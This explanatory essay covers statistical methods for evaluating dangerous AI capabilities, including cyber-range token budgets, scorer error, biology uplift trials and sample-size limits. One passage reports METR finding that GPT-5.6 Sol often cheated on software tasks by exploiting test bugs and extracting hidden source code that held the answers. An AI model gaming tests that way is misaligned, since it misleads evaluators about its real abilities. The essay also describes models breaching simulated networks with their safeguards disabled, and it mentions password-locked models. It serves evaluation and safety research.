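AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks. But partial progress would have been a warning, because the average number of completed steps rose steadily with the budget.

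The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested the later version and found that its performance had levelled off by that point, at a high average but short of the full 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in the comparison, had also levelled off, but apparently because it was stuck near the beginning. If a report gave only the shape of the curves, the strongest and weakest models would look alike.

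### Could a real attacker do the same?

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, objected that Mythos Preview began inside the network, with no monitoring or defensive tools. AISI had acknowledged these limits, and concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access.

A harder test has since addressed part of the objection. In December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.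 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that automated protection was running but no human or AI team was responding to alarms, and that AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. The results make it hard to maintain that these models can only break into badly protected networks, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could avoid detection by a competent security team.

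Another objection is that the software in the security tests told the model when it had succeeded, whereas a real attacker gets no such confirmation. This objection is weak for network attacks, because the attacker can usually see whether a login worked or a file opened. It is much stronger for questions of expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing further answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points against 13), and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

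Even the scores without feedback are generous, because the researchers gave credit if any answer in a run was correct, including one the model later abandoned. Someone without an answer key would have to choose among the answers. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench. So a biology result that depends on picking the one correct answer out of fifty should worry an evaluator less than a hacking result that depends on fifty attempts, unless the attacker can check the biology answers.

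### What the budgets cost

Runs with very large token budgets cost little. In AISI's security tests with a 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 a run, but their work predates Mythos Preview, so a run with a newer model might cost more. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

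At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of roughly $2.30 per million tokens, a billion-token run would cost about $2,300. Almost any adult in a rich country could afford the median Zero Energy run, and a small criminal group could afford the billion-token one. Cost is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a capability that appears at 50 or 100 million tokens. These prices don't include an attacker's more serious obstacles, which are getting past the model's safeguards, gaining a foothold in the target network and avoiding detection.

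A low success rate raises the cost of getting a success. Evaluators can account for this with the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $80 a run and a 30% success rate, it is about $270. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposed the measure.

Cost per success can also help evaluators choose a budget. AISI and Irregular both found that it fell and then rose again as budgets grew. This is expected, because each success is expensive when a very low budget allows few of them, and with a very high budget, money is spent on runs that can no longer succeed. The lowest point is the cheapest way to succeed, but an attacker who wants one particular target may be willing to pay far more.

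Comparing tokens per success can mislead if tasks differ in difficulty. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The short runs use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million, so short runs look more efficient. If every task had a 5% success rate in short runs, 25 of them would use as many tokens as one long run and give a 72% chance of at least one success. But the 5% may come entirely from a few easy tasks, in which case no number of short runs would solve a hard one.

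Evaluators still need a threshold for saying that a model has the capability. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty level at which the model drops below it. Whether 10% is sensible depends on the price of an attempt. At $80 per attempt, a model with a 10% success rate would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts, for a total of $1,760. For a severe harm, a threshold well below 10% would be easier to defend.

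### Rare behaviour among very many queries

One attacker might make a few hundred attempts, but the users of a popular model together send far more queries than any evaluator can test. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries will find nothing 99.9% of the time. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

Real queries are not equally risky, so the repeated-attempt formula needs a separate probability for each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. With n queries, the chance of at least one such answer is

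1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit a harmful answer, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries. They measure this probability for every test query, even those that produced only harmless answers, and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

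For example, suppose the worst query in a typical hundred succeeds one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst in a typical thousand succeeds one time in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The researchers assume it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.25, 1.69 and then 1.27. The forecast for the worst query in a million is 10⁻¹·²⁷, or about 5%. In practice, they fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

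They tested it on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which gives false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

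In most of these tests, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than collecting and reading thousands of answers. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. An answer with the right keyword may still be useless to an attacker, so even an accurate forecast of this kind does not predict uplift.

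The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. Attackers adapt, and anyone who finds a query that works can repeat or share it, which changes the mix of queries after release. The largest sets in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while a real deployment could be millions of times larger. A reassuring forecast is therefore weak grounds for leaving out safeguards, though an alarming one is still a good reason to add them before release. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release, so developers can update the forecast with the queries people actually send.

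## Scoring errors and how they change the apparent effect

Every success rate depends on a scorer, either a person or a program, deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Scorers misclassify some attempts, recording a success as a failure or a failure as a success. When genuine successes are rare, even a scorer that is wrong one time in twenty can record about as many false successes as real ones.

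### How errors change a success rate

Two numbers describe a scorer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of genuine successes that it records as successes, and specificity is the share of genuine failures that it records as failures. If the true success rate is p, the expected recorded rate r is

r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the successes that the scorer recognised, and the second counts the failures it marked as successes. This is the earlier formula for a recorded result, without elicitation.

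Suppose 5% of novices can do a task without a model and 10% can do it with one. The scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 10% |
| Genuine successes recorded | 4.5% | 9% |
| False successes recorded | 4.75% | 4.5% |
| Recorded success rate | 9.25% | 13.5% |

The model doubled the true success rate, but the recorded rate rose only 1.46-fold. Over half of the recorded successes in the unassisted group were actually failures.

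False successes cause nearly all of this distortion. If a scorer missed one success in ten but never marked a failure as a success, it would record true rates of 5% and 10% as 4.5% and 9%, which is still a doubling. A scorer that recognised every success but marked 5% of failures as successes would record 9.75% and 14.5%, a 1.49-fold rise. The unassisted group has 19 failures for every success, so the scorer has far more chances to mark a failure as a success than to miss a success.

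The gap between the groups also shrinks, from 5 percentage points to 4.25. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.85 here. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold, a trial would need about 430 people per group with perfect scoring and about 870 with this scorer.

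### Correcting the recorded rate

An evaluator who knows the scorer's error rates can turn the formula around:

p = (r + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 5%, for the unassisted group and (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 10%, for the assisted group.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates, usually by asking an expert to carefully re-score a sample. If the scorer passed 5 of 100 answers that the expert judged to be failures, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. This uncertainty matters a lot when successes are rare. With the same recorded rates, a specificity of 97% would give a corrected ratio of 1.7, and a specificity of 92% would give 4.4. At 90%, the corrected rate for the unassisted group would be negative, which is impossible. Evaluators should therefore report the corrected effect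 for a range of plausible error rates.

It is often easier to re-check every recorded success by hand. In this example, a trial with 100 people per group would have only about 23 to check. Removing the false successes leaves rates of 4.5% and 9%, which restores the twofold ratio without algebra. Both rates would still be slightly too low, because genuine successes recorded as failures remain uncounted. For an existence claim, where one overlooked success could change the answer, evaluators should also re-check a sample of the failures.

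### Errors that differ between groups

Scoring errors that are equally common in both groups shrink the expected effect but cannot create one, whereas errors that are more common in one group can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 5% of people succeed with or without the model. The grader passes 90% of the successes in both groups, but it also passes 5% of the failures in the unassisted group and 15% in the assisted group, because chatbots write confident, well-organised answers. The recorded success rates are then 9.25% and 18.75%, so a useless model appears to roughly double the success rate.

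A grader who distrusts answers that sound like a chatbot can hide a real effect. Suppose the true success rates are 5% in the unassisted group and 10% in the assisted group, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of failures in both. If the grader recognises 90% of the genuine successes in the unassisted group but only 45% in the assisted group, the recorded rates are 9.25% and 9%.

The usual protection is blinding, which means scorers don't know which group a result came from. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants submitted samples under code names. Two coordinators who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the two groups together before anyone measured them. The researchers also lowered the success threshold for one task fivefold after the study ended, but before they learned who was in which group. So they could not have picked the new threshold to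 favour one side, though it may have changed how many people passed.

Blinding is harder with written answers, because the style may reveal that a model helped. Evaluators can ask participants to fill in short, fixed fields, or have someone rewrite every answer in the same plain style. They can then ask the graders to guess which group each answer came from. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

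### Re-scoring the laboratory trial

A blinded scorer can still measure the wrong thing. In one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to assemble two small rings of DNA. Before starting the laboratory work, they had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. The researchers tracked progress through a series of steps, including requesting the correct materials.

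Of the 77 people assigned to use models, 60 requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 completed the task. It looked as if nearly everyone who requested materials had known what to do, and most had then failed at the lab work. Some commentators concluded that the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better advice from a chatbot would not help novices much.

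In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published a reanalysis that casts doubt on this explanation. They found that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. They then checked the participants' notebooks to find out which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

| Participants with models | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
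|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not a separate step | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the hands-on step | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

The original label was true, since those 56 people had included the correct materials in their requests. But it was a mistake to take this as evidence that they knew which materials to use. Of the 44 people who seemed to have failed at the bench, 27 (about 60%) were following a plan that could not have succeeded.

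The recoding does not change the trial's measured uplift on this task, because DNA sequencing showed whether participants had made the rings correctly. With models, 12 of 77 people completed the task, compared with 14 of 76 without them. The recoding does change the likely reason so many people failed. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, also described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong" in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The reanalysis adds a count of how many people never had a workable plan.

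Knowing why a model failed is most useful for predicting how newer models will perform. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also did much worse with poorly written prompts, which evaluators should expect from novices. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

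That is plausible, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. If all 60 people who requested materials had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 people, or roughly a third of the group, would have completed the task. If the people with bad plans also lacked the necessary laboratory skills, the number could have stayed at 12. Any gain would also depend on novices following the better advice.

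The 41% figure is probably a high estimate, and Rodriguez and colleagues write only that the rate could be that high. People who identified the right pieces may have been more careful than the others, and so better at laboratory work too. Using the last attempt also pushes the figure up, because someone who started with the right plan, failed in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure. The sample is also small, and 12 successes out of 29 are consistent with a true rate of about 26% to 59%. Participants could try as often as they liked, so the figure describes the chance of eventually finishing, not the chance of success on one attempt.

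These recoded counts cover only the group with models. To estimate uplift at the hands-on step, researchers would need to recode the internet group the same way, since its members may have made just as many planning mistakes. Even then, the comparison would not be fair. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start of the trial, but the people who reached a later step may differ between groups. If models helped weaker participants get through the planning, the group with models would have more weak participants at the hands-on step, and the models could appear to make people worse at laboratory work.

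SecureBio also had a public position on the question. About a week before the reanalysis appeared, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people overrate laboratory inexperience as a protection against misuse, and Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis. This is a weak reason to doubt the counts, because a notebook entry listing the pieces used leaves little room for interpretation, but deciding whether a model's advice caused the mistake takes more judgement. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of transcripts as an unsolved problem for such studies. A second team could make the result more convincing by coding both groups without knowing which was which.

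### One set of runs, three scoring rules

Evaluators can agree about what happened in a run and still disagree about whether it was a success. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

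METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

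The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Publishing only the standard estimate and its interval would have hidden this uncertainty, because the interval assumes that the scoring rule is right. The rule also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Either of the other estimates would put it far ahead.

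When cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model solved the tasks by permitted means. This can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. The score also depends on METR catching the cheating, because each undetected case is wrongly counted as a success.

If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model can pass by any means, which is a poor measure of software engineering because finding an answer is different from working it out. An evaluator concerned about hacking might still take the cheating seriously, because exploiting flaws in a test environment requires some of the same skills as exploiting flaws elsewhere. A test designed for those skills would measure them much more clearly than a time horizon inflated by cheating.

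Even discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. The cheating was so concentrated that removing it left no data for several informative long tasks. The tasks in METR's set take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer, so estimates of 71 and 270 hours depend on extrapolating far beyond them.

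METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. On that basis, it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on scores OpenAI supplied. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be better. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might also help.

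### Partial credit

When few people complete a task, evaluators often give partial credit. This uses more of the data and can reveal help that pass-or-fail scoring would miss, but it can also change which group appears to do better. In the DNA-assembly task, Hong and colleagues set an easier milestone that required only one of the two rings and allowed up to ten errors in it. Among participants with models, 28.6% reached the milestone, compared with 23.7% of those without. For full success, the rates were 15.6% with models and 18.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the data do not show which group was really better at the task.

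Across four of the trial's tasks, the assisted group was ahead on 21 of 22 recorded steps. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also gets credit for the first four, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead on every step. One step was requesting the correct materials, and the notebooks later showed that this was a poor measure of whether people had chosen them correctly.

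An average score can also hide large gains by a few people. In 2024 OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported a study in which 100 people answered questions with or without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the average by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Even a precise estimate would have been hard to interpret, because an average gain of one point could mean that ten people each went from 4 to 5, or that one person went from 0 to 10 while nine stayed the same. If a plan with a single serious mistake is useless, only the second result would be alarming. Evaluators should therefore decide before the study what score would count as usable help, and report both the average and the number of people who reached that score.

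A record of where people or models failed also needs careful reading. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan the construction of DNA molecules, using a simulator that reports only the first error that would make a plan fail. Any later errors go unreported, so fixing the first one might not make the plan work. The number of failures of each kind also depends on which techniques a model chooses. A model that often uses one technique will make more of the mistakes specific to it, even if it is no worse at that technique than other models.

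### Checking graders and tasks

Evaluators commonly test human graders by having two of them score the same answers independently. Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers fail. Suppose two graders each pass 10 answers out of 100, but only five answers get a pass from both. They agree on 90 answers, 85 fails and five passes. If each had chosen 10 answers to pass at random, they would still agree on 82 on average.

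Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, which is a much better description of two graders who disagree on most of the passes.

A third grader can settle disagreements between the first two, preferably without knowing who gave which score or which group the answer came from. The third grader should also check some of the answers on which the first two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. Choosing which answers to re-check can also introduce bias. If a team re-checks only the failures, the success rate can rise but not fall. If it re-checks only one group, it may create the unequal error between groups that blinding was meant to prevent.

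Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. *BenchBench-Cloning* acknowledges that agreement between its graders does not establish scientific validity. Two experts may share a mistaken belief, and two copies of the same model are even more likely to. Evaluators nevertheless use model judges because experts are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an automated grader on instructions for common laboratory procedures and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure it worked.

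Evaluators can measure a judge's accuracy by giving it answers of known quality. For example, experts can take a correct answer, insert one serious mistake and see whether the judge still passes it. They should test answers written by people and by models separately, because the judge may be more lenient with one kind. The results give the sensitivity and specificity for the correction formula, provided the test answers resemble the real ones.

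Faulty tasks also cause scoring errors. If one task in ten has a bug that lets any answer pass, true success rates of 5% and 10% become 14.5% and 19%, and a doubling looks like a 1.3-fold rise. If one task in ten rejects every answer, the rates become 4.5% and 9%, so the ratio stays the same but the model looks slightly less capable than it is. Before a study starts, evaluators should run a known correct answer and several wrong ones through the scorer for every task. Without this check, they cannot tell whether a task that nobody solved was too hard or broken.

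The best check on a written or simulated result is to try it in reality, where that is safe. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which includes one of the coding task sets that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices, reports such a test with harmless laboratory work. A model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three runs produced the intended DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation. The simulated test may have been too strict, but extra feedback in the real runs could also explain the whole difference. In those runs, people showed the model its error messages until the software accepted its instructions, whereas in the simulated test the model did not always check its own work. Three successes out of three are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 30%.

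## Small samples, rare successes and many comparisons

Even when every attempt is scored correctly, a study can give no clear answer because too few attempts succeeded. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine of 153 people completed the main sequence of tasks, four with models and five without. With so few successes, the trial would more often than not have missed even a doubling of the success rate, so the result doesn't rule out that the models helped.

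### The Active Site trial

Most of the researchers worked for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology. In the summer of 2025 they recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off.

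Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks used low-risk materials but required many of the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers chose one main outcome, completing all three "core" tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus).

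Blinded staff assessed the samples. The main comparison was an intention-to-treat analysis, which compared everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
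| DNA assembly (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The P values are one-sided, counting only differences that favour the models. A two-sided test would roughly double the P value of 0.059 for cell culture.

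Other measures favored the models. Half the assisted group had finished the cell-culture task by day 31, compared with day 45 for the other group. Assisted participants also tended to get further through each task even when they did not finish it. Under a statistical model of their progress, the probability that access to the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Over the eight weeks, however, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without became more confident that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

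### Why "no significant difference" was not "no effect"

With one more success, the assisted group would have matched the unassisted group on the main outcome, and with two more it would have done better. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The 95% interval excludes a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a safety limit, but includes a doubling.

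Luck mattered even more because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at the other two core tasks, only about two people in each group would have completed all three. In fact, four people did in one group and five in the other. The main result therefore depended heavily on which group a few able or persistent people ended up in.

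The researchers had expected far more successes. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the assisted group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They were furthest off on DNA assembly, where they expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed and only 18.4% did. Outside forecasters also overestimated the completion rates, predicting 12% and 27%.

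Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise to about 12%. For an odds ratio of 3, power was 73%. These figures may be slightly too high. They are close to what the simple test in the original plan would give, but the researchers switched to a stricter test because there were so few successes.

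A standard approximation shows how many people such a trial needs. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number in each group for 80% power at the usual two-sided 0.05 threshold is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For rates of 5% and 10%, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The number grows quickly as success becomes rarer, even though the model doubles the success rate in every row:

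| Success rate without and with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 325 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |

The last column meets the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues want for safety research. Each participant in the Active Site trial could spend 156 hours in the laboratory, so a trial with 430 people per group would need up to about 134,000 hours of laboratory time. A larger pilot study would need far less. It could show that a task is too hard for almost everyone, and the researchers could make it easier or allow more time before the main trial.

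### What the pooled analysis adds

Once the low completion rates were known, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of having models on that task

The analysis assumes that the five effects vary around a common average, so it pulls each task's estimate towards the others, most strongly for tasks with the least data. It estimates that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

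The analysis has two advantages over the main comparison. It uses 279 successes instead of nine, and it allows for some people being good at everything.

Pooling across tasks also makes assumptions that the trial could not check. A gain in cell culture raises the estimate for virus production, which is reasonable only if AI models help with both in similar ways. The researchers compared four versions of the analysis by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Including individual skill improved the predictions a great deal, but the versions with and without pooling scored almost the same (−309.0 and −310.8, where higher is better), so the decision to pool rests mainly on judgement.

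The estimate for a typical task is also a poor guide to how much models would help with a long project. If models raised the success rate on each of three unrelated tasks 1.42-fold, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. The rise would be smaller if the same people tended to succeed at all of them, as they did here.

Active Site's public summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice immediately after reporting the completion rates. That range matches the pooled analysis, but the interval for the direct comparison is much wider. A modest benefit from mid-2025 models is still the best interpretation of the whole trial, but the evidence is weak and depends on an unplanned analysis.

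### When nothing succeeds

Sometimes a model fails every run of a test. Setting the chance of this in n independent runs, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the highest true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 runs, this upper limit is 4.9%. The "rule of three" approximates the limit as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of runs, so it is about 1% after 300 runs without a success and about 0.1% after 3,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning from medicine, by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

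An upper limit of 4.9% on the success rate, from 60 runs without a success, is less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. At a true rate of 4.9%, an attacker who made 60 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However many runs the evaluators do, a clean test cannot rule out success by an attacker who tries as often as they did. To be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluators need about 58 clean runs for every attempt the attacker can make, or nearly 600 runs for ten attempts.

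*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the absence of a capability as a claim that needs its own test. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would be unacceptable, such as 5%, and tests whether the data show that the true rate is lower. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

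Low power here means that an evaluation would often fail to clear a model that is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%. If evaluators make 59 runs and clear the model only if none succeeds, they will fail to clear it about 45% of the time. If they make 181 runs, they can allow up to four successes with the same protection against clearing a dangerous model, and the 1% model would pass about 96% of the time.

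Evaluators can save runs by checking results as they arrive, provided they set the stopping rule in advance. Stopping whenever the results look good would make a wrong conclusion more likely. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results so far would be under two possible success rates. With rates of 5% and 1%, each success multiplies the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower one by five, and each failure reduces it by about 4%. The test stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other. For a model with a true rate of 1%, it would take roughly 110 runs on average instead of 181, a saving close to the 40% maximum they report.

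All these calculations assume independent runs. Sixty runs might consist of ten attempts at each of six tasks. If the model either always solves a task or never does, those runs provide only six independent samples, and the upper limit on the share of similar tasks the model can solve is 39%, not 4.9%. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. They find that the number of tests required depends on how much the testing environments differ. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives limits for AI agents on multi-step tasks. It presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as a calculation that holds only under stated assumptions, not as a finding about the systems tested.

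The limit also applies only to the set-up that the evaluators used. More runs with a poor scaffold give a more precise estimate of performance with that scaffold, but they don't measure how the model would perform with a better one.

When harms are rare, improving the tests can be far more useful than running more of them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures how strongly a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers, favours a safer model over a more dangerous one. If the two models would give harmful answers to 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 prompts, 520 clean answers are about 14 times as likely from the safer one. If the rates are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, which is almost no evidence.

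Suppose a skilled team could get harmful help from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. Kaur calculates that one failure by this team would be as informative as about 4,400 clean answers at the lower pair of rates. The 90% and 10% are invented, and nobody knows how often a real team would succeed against a dangerous model. Evaluators could estimate this by testing the team on models with known hidden abilities, such as METR's password-locked models.

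### Twenty tests and one alarming result

Evaluators usually run more than one comparison, since they may test several tasks, groups of users and versions of a prompt. Each comparison can produce a false positive by chance. If a model has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one has P below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts as significant only if P is below 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 5%.

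Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a particular effect at the usual threshold has only about a 41% chance after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. With the same data, the evaluators are then more likely to miss a dangerous effect of that size than to detect it.

The correction also does not account for consistent patterns across tests. Suppose five independent tests all give P = 0.04. None meets the corrected threshold of 0.01, but five such results would be very unlikely if the model had no effect. The Simes method, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also consider, compares the smallest P value with 0.01, the next smallest with 0.02 and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. Here the largest is below 0.05, so the method rejects the hypothesis that the model has no effect on any of the five outcomes, but it does not identify which effects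 are real.

When evaluators are testing whether capabilities are absent, correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to clear a model. To rule out a 5% success rate on one capability with 95% confidence, they need 59 runs without a success. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing any of 20 capabilities to at most 5%, they need 117 such runs on each. Whether a correction is cautious therefore depends on whether the evaluators are trying to show danger or safety.

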